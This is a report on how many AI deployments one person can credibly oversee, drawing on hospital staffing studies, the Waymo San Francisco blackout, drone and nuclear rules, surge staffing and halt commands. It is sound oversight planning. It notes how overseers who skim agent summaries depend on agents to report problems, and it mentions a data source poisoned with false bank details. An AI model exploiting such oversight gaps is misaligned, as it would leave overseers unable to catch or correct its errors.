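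Even one agent may be hard to oversee closely because it can write faster than a person reads. According to figures that Long and colleagues collected, coding agents produce text about six to nine times as fast as an adult reads. They also cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that a single user task leads to roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading that output would take over 13 minutes. An overseer who did nothing else could read the output of about four such tasks an hour, whether they came from one agent or four.

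In practice, people skim. One developer in the interviews read summaries and progress notes and did not look at the code. This saves a lot of time, but the overseer depends on the agent to mention any problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone who approves an agent's actions has to keep track of its goals, its plan, what it has done and what it is doing, and that current interfaces are not designed to support this. Someone overseeing several agents has to remember all of this for each one.

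A firm should record how much of the output its overseer reads. If she supervises ten agents by reading one-line summaries, her span of ten depends on the summaries being accurate. An overseer who reads every payment decision in full may have a span of two, with less risk of missing something.

### Short sessions and unusual participants

None of these experiments reproduces a normal working week. The robot sessions lasted eight minutes, the car trials 15 and the coding tasks 20. Veitch and colleagues compared five minutes of passive monitoring with 30, and found that the longer wait affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance. Even half an hour is much shorter than a shift, and a person overseeing AI deployments may go for days without a serious problem. That person's limit could be lower than in the experiments, because they may stop paying attention, or higher, because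 practice makes them faster.

The participants also differ from the people a firm would employ. The car supervisors were experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring, and most of the robot operators were students. The people in the AI studies were mostly technology workers who already used such tools. They are probably better than average at understanding an agent's output, but may also be more inclined to trust it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. Twelve of its 17 developers worked for the same company, and the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks that were easy to review afterwards.

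The outcomes measured in these experiments are also a limited guide to real harm. Participants lost one point for each lost robot, whereas a wrongly rejected job applicant may lose a livelihood. The AI studies mostly recorded speed, correctness, confidence and how tiring people found the work. In a survey before the ParallelPilot experiment, 14 of the 16 developers said that switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 11 had missed changes in an agent's status. These answers give reason to expect more mistakes as the number of agents rises, but they do not show how many agents it takes before someone is harmed.

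The experiments are most useful for showing how supervision fails. People help the wrong machine first, mix up two similar machines, trust a reassuring signal, or accept a result because the steps look sensible. A firm can look for each of these failures in its own records, even if its deployments are very different from robots in a maze.

### Why "three to seven agents" is not an established limit

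The figures that seem to support a range such as three to seven agents per person count different things. Emergency managers recommend three to seven subordinates per supervisor, but these are people who can use their own judgement and report problems. The car supervisors monitored best with five to seven cars, and their task was to watch video for vehicles that had stopped. Developers typically run two to four agents out of habit, and that number partly reflects how long they have to wait for an agent.

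None of these figures comes from an experiment that gave people three, seven and 12 AI agents and compared how many serious errors they missed. The range is therefore an analogy supported by anecdotes. It may be about right for agents that need frequent help with varied work. It would be far too low for 20 internal search tools that need attention twice a month, and possibly too high for two agents that make credit decisions.

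More capable agents will not necessarily raise the number either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research published through August 2026, found that the evidence that agents can take more kinds of action is stronger than the evidence that they complete tasks robustly, recover from mistakes or allow independent verification. An agent that gains access to a payment system may work longer without help and still need closer supervision than before.

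A firm can run its own version of the robot experiment. It could start each overseer with four real deployments, raise the number in steps, and hold each step for several full shifts. At each step it would count the cases overseers cleared and, separately, the serious problems they missed. If they cleared more cases with each increase up to 12 deployments but began to miss serious problems at eight, the limit would be below eight.

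## Checking the limit against hospitals and audit firms

In the experiments on robots, cars and AI agents, nobody was hurt when a supervisor missed something. Hospitals record deaths and complications, and in many hospitals one named doctor covers several operations at once, so researchers can use their records to check whether more patients are harmed as the number of simultaneous operations rises. These doctors resemble the overseer who answers live escalations. The chief operating officer, whose duties are spread over weeks, is more like an audit firm partner who signs audit reports for many clients a year.

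### Medicare's limit of four operations

In the United States, one anaesthesiologist often directs the anaesthesia in several operating rooms while a nurse anaesthetist or another clinician stays with each patient. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, calls this medical direction and pays for it only up to four cases at once. Under the rule, which FindLaw's *Conditions for payment* reproduces, the doctor must do seven things for each patient:

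- examine and evaluate the patient beforehand;
- prescribe the anaesthesia plan;
- take part personally in the most demanding stages, including induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (waking the patient) where they apply;
- make sure that a qualified person carries out everything else in the plan;
- check on the anaesthesia at frequent intervals;
- stay physically present and available for emergencies;
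- provide any care the patient needs afterwards.

The doctor may not take on other work that would interfere with these duties, and must personally record in the patient's notes that she has met the conditions. None of the AI laws combines a numerical limit with a list of required acts like this. The list probably does more than the limit to keep the doctor involved, since even without the limit, no doctor could examine 20 patients, be present when each one woke up, and direct all 20 operations at once.

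The rule is a condition of payment, so it does not forbid a fifth case. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, describes medical direction as a billing distinction that requires more involvement from the doctor than "medical supervision". The payment gives doctors a reason to work close to the limit. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, directing a case pays a doctor half the fee for performing it alone. Directing four equal cases therefore earns twice as much as performing one alone.

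The rule gives no reason for choosing four, and other countries have chosen different numbers. *Anesthesia Assistants (Nurses and Non-nurses) in Japan* reports that the Japanese society of anaesthesiologists wants one doctor for each specially trained nurse, with no doctor supervising several rooms.

### More complications within the limit

In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), Burns and colleagues examined whether patients do worse when their anaesthesiologist covers more operations at once. They studied records of major inpatient surgery, excluding heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals from 2010 to 2017. They used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering during that patient's surgery.

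Hospitals do not assign patients to busy and less busy doctors at random, so a simple comparison could be misleading. Burns and colleagues used propensity scores, which estimate how likely a patient was to receive each level of staffing, given the patient's recorded characteristics. They matched 578,815 patients with similar scores into four groups that were similar in patients' health, type of operation and hospital.

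When the anaesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two operations, 5.06% of patients died within 30 days or had a serious complication, such as a heart problem or an infection. The rate was 5.25% with two to three operations and 5.75% with three to four. Risk was about 14% higher in the last group than in the first, although every doctor in the study was within Medicare's limit.

The difference of about seven more bad outcomes per 1,000 operations is small for one patient, but it amounts to about 460 extra deaths or complications among the 67,010 patients in the group with three to four operations. The increase with two to three operations was less than a third as large, but that group had 216,193 patients, so it had about 410 extra cases. A hospital that looked only at its most heavily loaded doctors would miss nearly half of these extra cases.

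Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that addressing the differences could reduce adverse events for "hundreds of thousands of patients". This seems too high, because at seven extra adverse events per 1,000 operations, it would take over 14 million operations with three to four overlapping cases to produce 100,000 extra events.

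Matching can remove only the differences that hospitals record. If hospitals give anaesthesiologists more operations to cover at once on days when nurses and beds are also short, some of the extra complications may be due to those shortages. The true effect could also be larger than the measured one, if doctors avoided covering four rooms when patients looked fragile in ways the records don't show. Kheterpal said anaesthesiologists have long thought that covering four rooms should be reserved for situations where it seems safe. The result is good evidence that risk can rise before a doctor reaches the legal limit, but weaker evidence of how much. It also can't show what happens with five operations, because no doctor in the study averaged more than four.

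### Why coincidence sets the limit

An anaesthesiologist covering four operations may have plenty of free time on average and still be needed in two rooms at once. Suppose each operation lasts three hours and needs her for 30 minutes, at moments unrelated to the other operations. If each of n operations needs her for a fraction p of the time, the share of time when at least two need her is:

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

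Here p is 30/180, or one-sixth.

| Operations | Share of her time they need | Share of the time when two or more need her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 3% |
| 3 | 50% | 7% |
| 4 | 67% | 13% |

Going from two operations to four doubles her work but makes clashes nearly five times as common. Even with four, she is below the 70% utilisation ceiling, so a firm that checked only her average load would see no problem.

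The same formula applies to an overseer whose deployments each need five minutes of her time every two hours. With 12 deployments, two or more need her at the same time 9% of the time, and with 16 this rises to 14%. These are roughly the table's figures for three and four operations. The operating-room inputs are invented, so the similarity does not show that 16 deployments are as risky as four operations. Still, the calculation is a reason to prefer the lower end of the calculated range of 12 to 16 when a deployment cannot safely wait.

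Real operations need the anaesthesiologist at the same time more often than this because many start together. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, studied a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They listed the moments when an anaesthesiologist should be present, such as induction, emergence, turning the patient over, and dangerous changes in oxygen or blood pressure. Then they counted how many were happening in each minute of the day.

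With one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, the hospital would have 12 for its 24 rooms, and on 35% of days that would have been too few to cover every critical moment for at least five minutes. With one for every three rooms, it would have eight, and the same shortage would have occurred on 99% of days. The peak almost always came by 8 a.m., when the first operations were starting. Those first cases needed the anaesthesiologist for 22 minutes on average, so if she had three patients ready at once, the second would wait about 22 minutes and the third about 44.

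Shortages were much less common later in the day. Leaving out staff breaks and the critical moments up to 8 a.m., Epstein and Dexter found a shortage on no days at a ratio of one to two and on 14% of days at one to three. A hospital could therefore avoid many of the clashes by staggering its first operations, without hiring anyone. A firm that re-tests all its deployments on the first Monday of the month could stagger that work too.

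The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected strongly to the study. Abouleish and Stead, writing for one of its committees, said Epstein and Dexter had mislabeled "overlaps" as "lapses", because in practice the second operation may start late. In a separate letter, the society's officers said the definition of a critical moment was too broad and that the study had no data on what really happened.

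This is a fair criticism of the word "lapses". Dangerous changes in a patient's condition made up only about 15% of the critical minutes, and the study shows how often one person would have had to be in two places at once, not that any patient was left without a doctor who was needed. It may underestimate the problem in one respect, because Epstein and Dexter assumed that any free anaesthesiologist could step in for any other. The chief operating officer's colleagues can't cover for her in this way if they have never seen the applicant-ranking tool.

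Clashes are a plausible explanation for the extra complications, but neither study tested it, because Burns and colleagues did not measure clashes and Epstein and Dexter did not measure complications.

### Nurses and minimum staffing ratios

Nurse staffing is the most studied example of one person dividing attention among patients. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of the research, describes a 2014 review of 35 studies that found strong evidence linking lower nurse staffing to more deaths and falls. But almost all the studies compared hospitals with different staffing levels, and a hospital with more nurses may also have better equipment and healthier patients.

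*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, compared the nursing hours available with the hours patients needed, given how ill they were. This way of measuring workload suits AI deployments better than a simple count. Patients needed an average of 4.5 hours of nursing a day, and the wards had 2.6 hours per patient. The risk of death was 59% lower where staffing met more than 90% of the need than where it did not.

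Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to staffing alone. Very ill patients need more hours of nursing, so the same number of nurses meets a smaller share of their need, and they are also more likely to die. An AI register could have the same problem. Troublesome deployments need more hours and cause more incidents, so their owners would look overstretched and careless even if they were neither.

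Queensland, Australia, offers stronger evidence because the state changed its staffing by law. From July 2016, it required 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse for every four patients by day and every seven at night on many of their wards. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that did not have to comply. By 2018, the odds of dying within 30 days had fallen by 11% in the 27 hospitals and had not changed significantly in the others. The state did not choose the hospitals at random, so other differences may have contributed. But the study followed the same hospitals before and after the change, so its result is harder to explain away than a difference between good and bad hospitals.

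Nurses care for patients themselves, so these results are relevant to overseers who handle cases but provide little evidence about an executive who is accountable for them. They also show that a minimum nurse-to-patient ratio can improve outcomes when it increases staffing.

### Surgeons with two operating rooms

In overlapping surgery, a senior surgeon moves between two operating rooms, doing the critical parts of each operation while junior surgeons do the rest. *Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) explains that the aim is to remove idle time between patients. Massachusetts General Hospital paid more than $33 million in settlements over the practice, without accepting liability.

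The largest comparisons found little or no harm on average. Sun and colleagues (2019) studied 66,430 operations, 8,224 of them overlapping, at eight centres. Becker's Hospital Review's *Overlapping surgery is safe, except for high-risk patients* reports that 1.9% of patients died in hospital after overlapping operations and 12.8% had complications, compared with 1.6% and 11.8% after other operations. Neither difference was statistically significant. OR Manager's *Association of overlapping, nonconcurrent surgery with patient outcomes* (2019) summarises another study, which covered 61,525 procedures at one hospital. Patients whose operations overlapped were no more likely than matched patients to return to surgery or be readmitted.

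The lack of a significant difference in the first study is less reassuring than it sounds, because with only 8,224 overlapping operations it was harder to tell a real increase in complications from chance. The gap in complications was one percentage point, larger than the 0.69-point gap that Burns and colleagues found in anaesthesia.

Some groups of patients did worse after overlapping operations, which the average did not show. According to HealthDay (2019), 5.8% of high-risk patients died after overlapping operations, compared with 4.7% after operations that did not overlap, and 29.2% had complications, compared with 27.0%. The Harvard Gazette's *With two major exceptions overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (2019) reports that patients having coronary bypass operations also did worse. Overlapping operations took an average of 204 minutes, compared with 173 for others, so some of the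 time the surgeon saved between patients was added to the time patients spent in surgery.

A firm's own averages could mislead it in the same way. Suppose that doubling the chief operating officer's list raises the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4% at her four high-harm deployments and leaves it at 2% at the other 36. The average across all 40 rises from 2% to 2.2%, which looks harmless. The firm should therefore check the high-harm deployments separately before it concludes that a longer list is safe.

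These studies also include little information about who was working while the surgeon was away. *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes* (Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data in a later study of 87,000 operations did not show which tasks overlapped, how complex they were or how experienced the staff were. Experience matters because a senior trainee can do much of an operation with little help. Doctors seem to take this into account when they judge their own limits. In a survey, *Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices*, emergency physicians said they could safely supervise more trainee doctors than staff who were not doctors. Likewise, a reliable invoice agent with a long record should take up less of an overseer's capacity than an agent the firm launched last week.

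### Audit partners with many clients

An audit partner signs the opinion on a company's accounts after a team has done most of the checking. The work takes weeks or months, and the partner can plan much of it, so a partner with 14 clients resembles the chief operating officer more closely than a doctor with four patients does. Research has given mixed results on whether too many clients make a partner less careful, which is the assumption behind India's legal limit on audits.

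Sundgren and Svanström (2014), in *Auditor-in-Charge Characteristics and Going-Concern Reporting*, studied Swedish companies that went bankrupt. A good auditor will often have warned beforehand that such a company might not survive. Auditors with more clients were less likely to have given this warning, which suggests that they looked less closely or were slower to challenge the client.

Goodwin and Wu (2016) argued in *What is the Relationship Between Audit Partner Busyness and Audit Quality?* that if partners take on only as many clients as they can manage, the most capable will have the most clients, and their work need not be any worse. One should therefore not expect a simple relationship between busyness and quality. Their results for listed companies in Australia fitted this argument, since busier partners did not generally produce lower-quality audits.

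The two results can both be right, because the companies and countries differed. The second is also easy to misuse. If capable partners already have as many clients as they can handle, comparing busy and less busy partners will show no difference, yet giving any of them ten more clients could still do damage. Similarly, if a firm finds that its busiest AI owners have no more incidents than the others, it may have assigned the current deployments sensibly, but it still doesn't know whether anyone can take on more. To find out, it would have to follow the same owner as her list grows, for example after she inherits a departing colleague's deployments.

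### Applying hospital evidence to AI deployments

Most firms would find it hard to notice an increase as small as the one in anaesthesia. If serious errors rose from 5.06% to 5.75% of cases, a firm would need to check about 17,000 cases at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. The claims-handling system that sends 300 decisions a day for approval would take about 11 working weeks to produce that many, and the firm would have to check every one. In that system, the increase would add about two serious errors a day, or some 500 a year. A short trial that finds no extra errors at a higher workload is therefore weak evidence that the workload is safe.

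The hospital ratios also depend on a trained clinician who stays with each patient and can act at once while the anaesthesiologist is elsewhere. When an agent pays suppliers, usually nobody is watching each payment, so an overseer of four such agents has less protection than a doctor covering four operations, unless the agents reliably stop when something goes wrong.

Speed can make an AI deployment harder to cover than a patient, because an agent could repeat a mistake in hundreds of payments before the overseer opens the first alert. But many AI errors, unlike a patient's death, can be reversed. A firm can ask for a wrong payment back, or reconsider a rejected applicant if it finds the error before it fills the job. When a task's errors are reversible, one overseer can reasonably cover more deployments than a hospital clinician covers patients, provided that somebody finds the errors in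 time to reverse them.

Patients also rarely deteriorate for the same reason at the same moment. The morning peak in Philadelphia came from the timetable, and the hospital could predict it. A faulty update could make all 12 of an overseer's deployments need her at the same time, at an unpredictable hour.

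## Staffing for the moment when many systems need help at once

Suppose a faulty update makes all 12 of an overseer's deployments escalate at once. If each takes five minutes to handle, she reaches the last one after 55 minutes, and the average wait is 27.5 minutes instead of the usual five. The extra hour of work would barely change her monthly utilisation.

In the average-load queue, deployments needed help independently of one another. Each of the 12 takes up 1/24 of her time, so if they were independent, the chance that all 12 needed her at a given moment would be 1 in 24^12, or about one in 37 quadrillion. But if they all run on the same model and its supplier releases a bad update once a year, all 12 will need her at once about once a year. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

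To plan for many systems needing help at once, a firm can start from the longest wait it could accept. If that is 15 minutes and each case takes five minutes, one person can start four cases in time, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 minutes, so 12 simultaneous cases need three people.

| Longest acceptable wait | Cases one person can start in time | People needed for 12 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 6 |
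| 10 minutes | 3 | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 3 |
| 25 minutes | 6 | 2 |
| 55 minutes | 12 | 1 |

This sets a second limit besides the one for ordinary days. If a deployment can safely wait no more than 15 minutes, one person working alone should oversee at most four such deployments that depend on the same model, even if her average load leaves room for 12.

The table assumes one case per deployment, but the customer-service agent with 500 copies could send hundreds at once.

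### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has had a surge of this kind on public streets. Its cars drive themselves but can request advice from a human remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles.

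A firm can't cite Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent as proof that one person can answer for 43 AI deployments, because no agent is accountable for 43 cars. Agents answer the next request from any car rather than watching particular ones, and the car's software determines whether to follow their advice.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California regulator that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

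Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the cars did not necessarily need help every time.

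The waiting also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on it. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city cautions that it did not design its records to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that the power cut itself caused much of the disruption.

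So the hotline, the backup for reporting a blocked street, failed at the same time as the main queue and for the same reason. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response. A firm that expects staff to phone the AI team when the alert queue is full should check whether the same few people answer both.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. Asking for confirmation and waiting is sensible for one car at a dark traffic signal, but hundreds of cars were following the same rule in the same part of the city.

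### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they had worked during smaller outages, and the company was now refining them to suit its current scale. Other firms probably have similar rules. An instruction such as "ask a human if unsure" may produce three questions a day in a pilot and 3,000 in full deployment, so its owner should review it whenever volume grows.

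Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Waymo promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders, but did not mention hiring more agents in its account.

Reducing the number of questions is cheaper than employing enough people to answer them all, and it works immediately. But it also removes some human checks when the streets are least normal. This is probably a reasonable trade for Waymo, whose cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It would be a worse trade for an invoice agent that sends many questions because someone has tampered with its data, since those questions alert staff to the problem.

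Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a public conference in January, Waymo's representative told the regulator only that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The company did not release the count of stops until three weeks later. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and agreed with officials that companies rely too much on first responders to move disabled vehicles.

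The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman similarly argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it could handle an earthquake. An AI register could likewise require a new surge plan each time the number of deployments on one model doubles.

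### What Senator Markey could not find out

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their self-driving vehicles use remote help. All seven refused to say how often humans intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, wrote that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo also withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, but gave the number of agents on duty and its approximate fleet size.

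Waymo argued in its reply that the raw number of requests is not material, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. If so, the number would be a poor measure of how well the cars drive, but it would still be essential for judging whether 70 agents are enough.

Waymo says an agent's interaction with a car typically lasts only seconds. If each took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, more than the 7,000 dark signals that the cars crossed in the whole day. On this rough estimate, there should have been little or no backlog. Perhaps far fewer agents were free to help in San Francisco, or requests took much longer than usual, or cars asked repeatedly at the same signal. Waymo withheld the figures needed to tell which of these happened.

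The investigation found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Typical delays in sending information between vehicle and agent ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and there is no federal standard for how much delay is safe. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey called the industry's safety practices a patchwork.

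Every company also said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's report casts doubt on this by citing a federal investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Agents hurrying through a backlog may well make more such mistakes, so a firm should not count on the vehicle to catch them.

Before a firm relies on human support from its AI supplier, it should ask for the kind of information Markey was refused: how many requests the support staff received in an ordinary hour and in their busiest hour so far, how long each request took, and how many other customers share the same staff. The supplier could provide these figures in confidence.

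### How regulators set ratios for remote supervision

Regulators have set very different ratios, largely because the people they regulate do different jobs. Since December 2025, Germany has allowed people to drive cars on public roads from a control station. The remote driver steers and brakes, so one person can drive only one car at a time. German law also provides for technical supervisors of fully autonomous vehicles. A supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate a car but does not drive it, and the law sets no fixed number of cars per supervisor.

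China long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. The article attributes the ratio partly to concern about taxi drivers losing their jobs. The ratio may therefore reflect labour policy as much as the limits of human attention, and it would be a mistake to treat it as experimental evidence of how many AI deployments one person can oversee.

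The United States is moving from a fixed limit on how many drones one person may fly to a judgement about each operation. Under the current rule for small drones, one person may fly only one at a time without a waiver. This limit applies even when flights are automated, according to guidance quoted by Rupprecht Law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a new rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. A flight coordinator would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), coordinators could not have more aircraft than they can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions".

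Those last words are the part of the proposal most useful for AI. A company would have to consider what happens when bad weather or a lost radio link affects many drones at once. It could not justify a ratio by showing that coordinators are idle most of the day.

According to Pilot Institute, a drone training company, the manufacturer's manual would have to state the ratio of aircraft to coordinators. The EU AI Act similarly provides for suppliers to specify oversight measures, but without an explicit number. A manufacturer knows the aircraft well but has a commercial reason to state a generous ratio. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency would evaluate, case by case, plans to fly several drones, which gives it a chance to object. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reads the draft as allowing one supervisor for a whole fleet in some highly automated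 operations, but only one drone per supervisor in others.

The proposal would also limit a company's fleet to 100 aircraft under an ordinary permit for package delivery and 25 under one for aerial surveys. These limits do not allow one coordinator to oversee 100 drones.

In early December 2026, the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July, and the FAA had until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A transport department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said the rule would closely match what was already public.

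The International Maritime Organization's position is that every autonomous ship needs a human master, who may be ashore. Its work on a code for these ships does not appear to set how many ships one master can be responsible for. This separates who answers for the ship from how many people it takes to run it, two questions that a ratio tends to combine.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved a NuScale design in which operators run up to 12 small nuclear reactors from one control room, and in 2021 it accepted a minimum crew of three licensed operators. NuScale had put crews through demanding simulator scenarios involving several reactors, and had designed the reactors to shut down and cool themselves without an operator's help. Three people can be responsible for 12 reactors partly because no reactor urgently needs them in an emergency. An AI firm that wants a similar ratio would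 need similar evidence, including a test in which several deployments fail at the same time.

### Causes that AI deployments share

The chief operating officer's 40 deployments look separate in the register, but many may depend on the same few things. Four kinds of shared cause matter most, and they need different responses.

| Shared cause | Example | Why staff may be slow to notice | First response |
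|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | The supplier changes the model behind the chatbot, the ranking tool and the invoice agent | All three keep running, but their work gets worse | Go back to the previous version, if the supplier still offers it |
| Outage | The cloud service that hosts 20 deployments fails | The dashboards may run on the same service | Hold the work or switch to manual processing |
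| Poisoned data source | Someone plants false bank details in a database that several agents read | The agents agree with one another, which makes the details look right | Cut off the source and trace the decisions that used it |
| Security flaw | Attackers can take over any agent that uses a certain software component | Only one agent has been attacked so far | Halt or isolate every agent that uses the component, including those that seem healthy |

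An outage usually produces a burst of alerts, as in San Francisco. A bad model update may produce no alerts, in which case the surge of work comes later, when customers complain or somebody reads a sample of the output. By then the overseer must correct a backlog of decisions as well as repair the systems.

The register should list each deployment's model, supplier, hosting service, main data sources and shared software components. During an incident, staff can then find within minutes every deployment that the fault might affect, so the chief operating officer doesn't have to ask 40 teams what they use.

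When problems share a cause, one correction may fix them all. But an overseer who takes alerts in order of arrival could be on her fourth before she realises that they are related. Alerting software should group such alerts, and a sudden rise in the total should trigger a separate warning, like the one Waymo added.

Standing duties can also surge. Suppose the supplier withdraws an old model at short notice and the chief operating officer has to re-test all 14 deployments in her calculated span. At six hours for each of the four high-harm deployments and two hours for each of the other ten, this would take 44 hours, more than her 35-hour week. Using only the 10.5 hours a week she keeps free, she would need over four weeks. She would have to get help, ask the supplier for more time or switch some deployments off.

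### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is usually to give each deployment a safe default for when nobody answers. Interiano explains that Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if no remote specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. An invoice agent could hold a payment, and a chatbot could take a message for a human to answer the next day. If 8 of an overseer's 12 deployments can safely wait until the next day, she has only 4 urgent cases in a surge and reaches the last one after 15 minutes.

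However, stopping is not always safe, and a default that is safe for one system may be harmful when many use it at once. One held payment is a minor inconvenience, but if every invoice agent holds payments for a week, small suppliers may be unable to pay their staff. For each default, the firm should ask what would happen if every deployment that shares a dependency switched to that default at once, and how long that would be tolerable.

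A firm can also reduce the incoming work. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they are overloaded, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. The applicant-ranking tool could similarly stop accepting new batches until its overseer has caught up. Reducing the incoming work loses revenue or causes delays, so managers may resist it unless the firm has agreed in advance when to do it.

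Reserve staff are more expensive. One overseer can handle 12 deployments at 50% utilisation on an ordinary day, but the firm needs three people to keep every wait within 15 minutes in a surge. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people on 35-hour weeks. The two extra seats would take about ten people, before allowing for holidays and illness, and those people would have little to do on most days.

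Staff on call cost less but arrive later. If two colleagues log on after 20 minutes, the overseer will have finished four cases by then, and the three of them can start the remaining eight within the next ten minutes, so the last case waits 30 minutes instead of 55. This works only if the colleagues know the deployments and have permission to act on them. Reserve staff can do other work until they are needed, provided the same incident doesn't interrupt that work too.

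Another option is to divide deployments that share a dependency among different people. Suppose three overseers have 36 deployments, 12 from each of three suppliers, and each case takes five minutes to handle. If each overseer takes all the deployments from one supplier, a fault at that supplier gives one person 12 cases and the other two none. If each takes four from every supplier, the same fault gives each of them four cases, and the longest wait before someone starts on a case falls from 55 minutes to 15.

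The drawback is that all three have to learn three suppliers' systems, and every supplier's faults now interrupt all of them. Each sees only a third of the alerts, so they may take longer to recognise a common cause. The firm can limit this delay by making one person responsible for the shared model, including following the supplier's updates and coordinating the response. The same division also helps with accountability, because if the chief operating officer and two colleagues each own some of the deployments on a model, none of them has to re-test everything when the model changes.

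### Stopping many systems and overseeing them

A firm may also want a single command that halts many systems. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This can prevent a lot of harm when an agent acts quickly. For example, an invoice agent that makes a payment every ten seconds would make at most four more before it stopped.

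The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and the decision may take much longer. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. In that time the invoice agent would make 330 payments. The firm should therefore decide beforehand who may order a halt and on what evidence. It might let any overseer halt every deployment on a model if three overseers report the same fault within ten minutes. Such a rule will cause some unnecessary halts, and staff need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable one.

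Even after a prompt halt, people still have work to do. Reports of trouble with robotaxis in San Francisco peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo says it had suspended its service, because many cars were still in the street. Halting the invoice agent would not reverse the payments it had already made, and employees would have to pay the remaining invoices by hand.

An executive may be able to halt 40 deployments without overseeing any of them. Credible oversight requires authority, time and information, and a halt command supplies only the authority to stop a system completely. The executive still needs time and information to notice that the ranking tool has become unfair, to choose a smaller correction when one would be enough, and to decide when it is safe to restart.

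Restarting deployments takes more work than stopping them. One person can halt 40 deployments with a single command, but if each needs a 30-minute check before it resumes, the checks take 20 hours. The firm should decide the restart order in advance, based on how much harm results from each deployment being off. A fraud detector may need to come back first, or stay on throughout unless it is the problem, while an internal drafting tool can wait until the following week.

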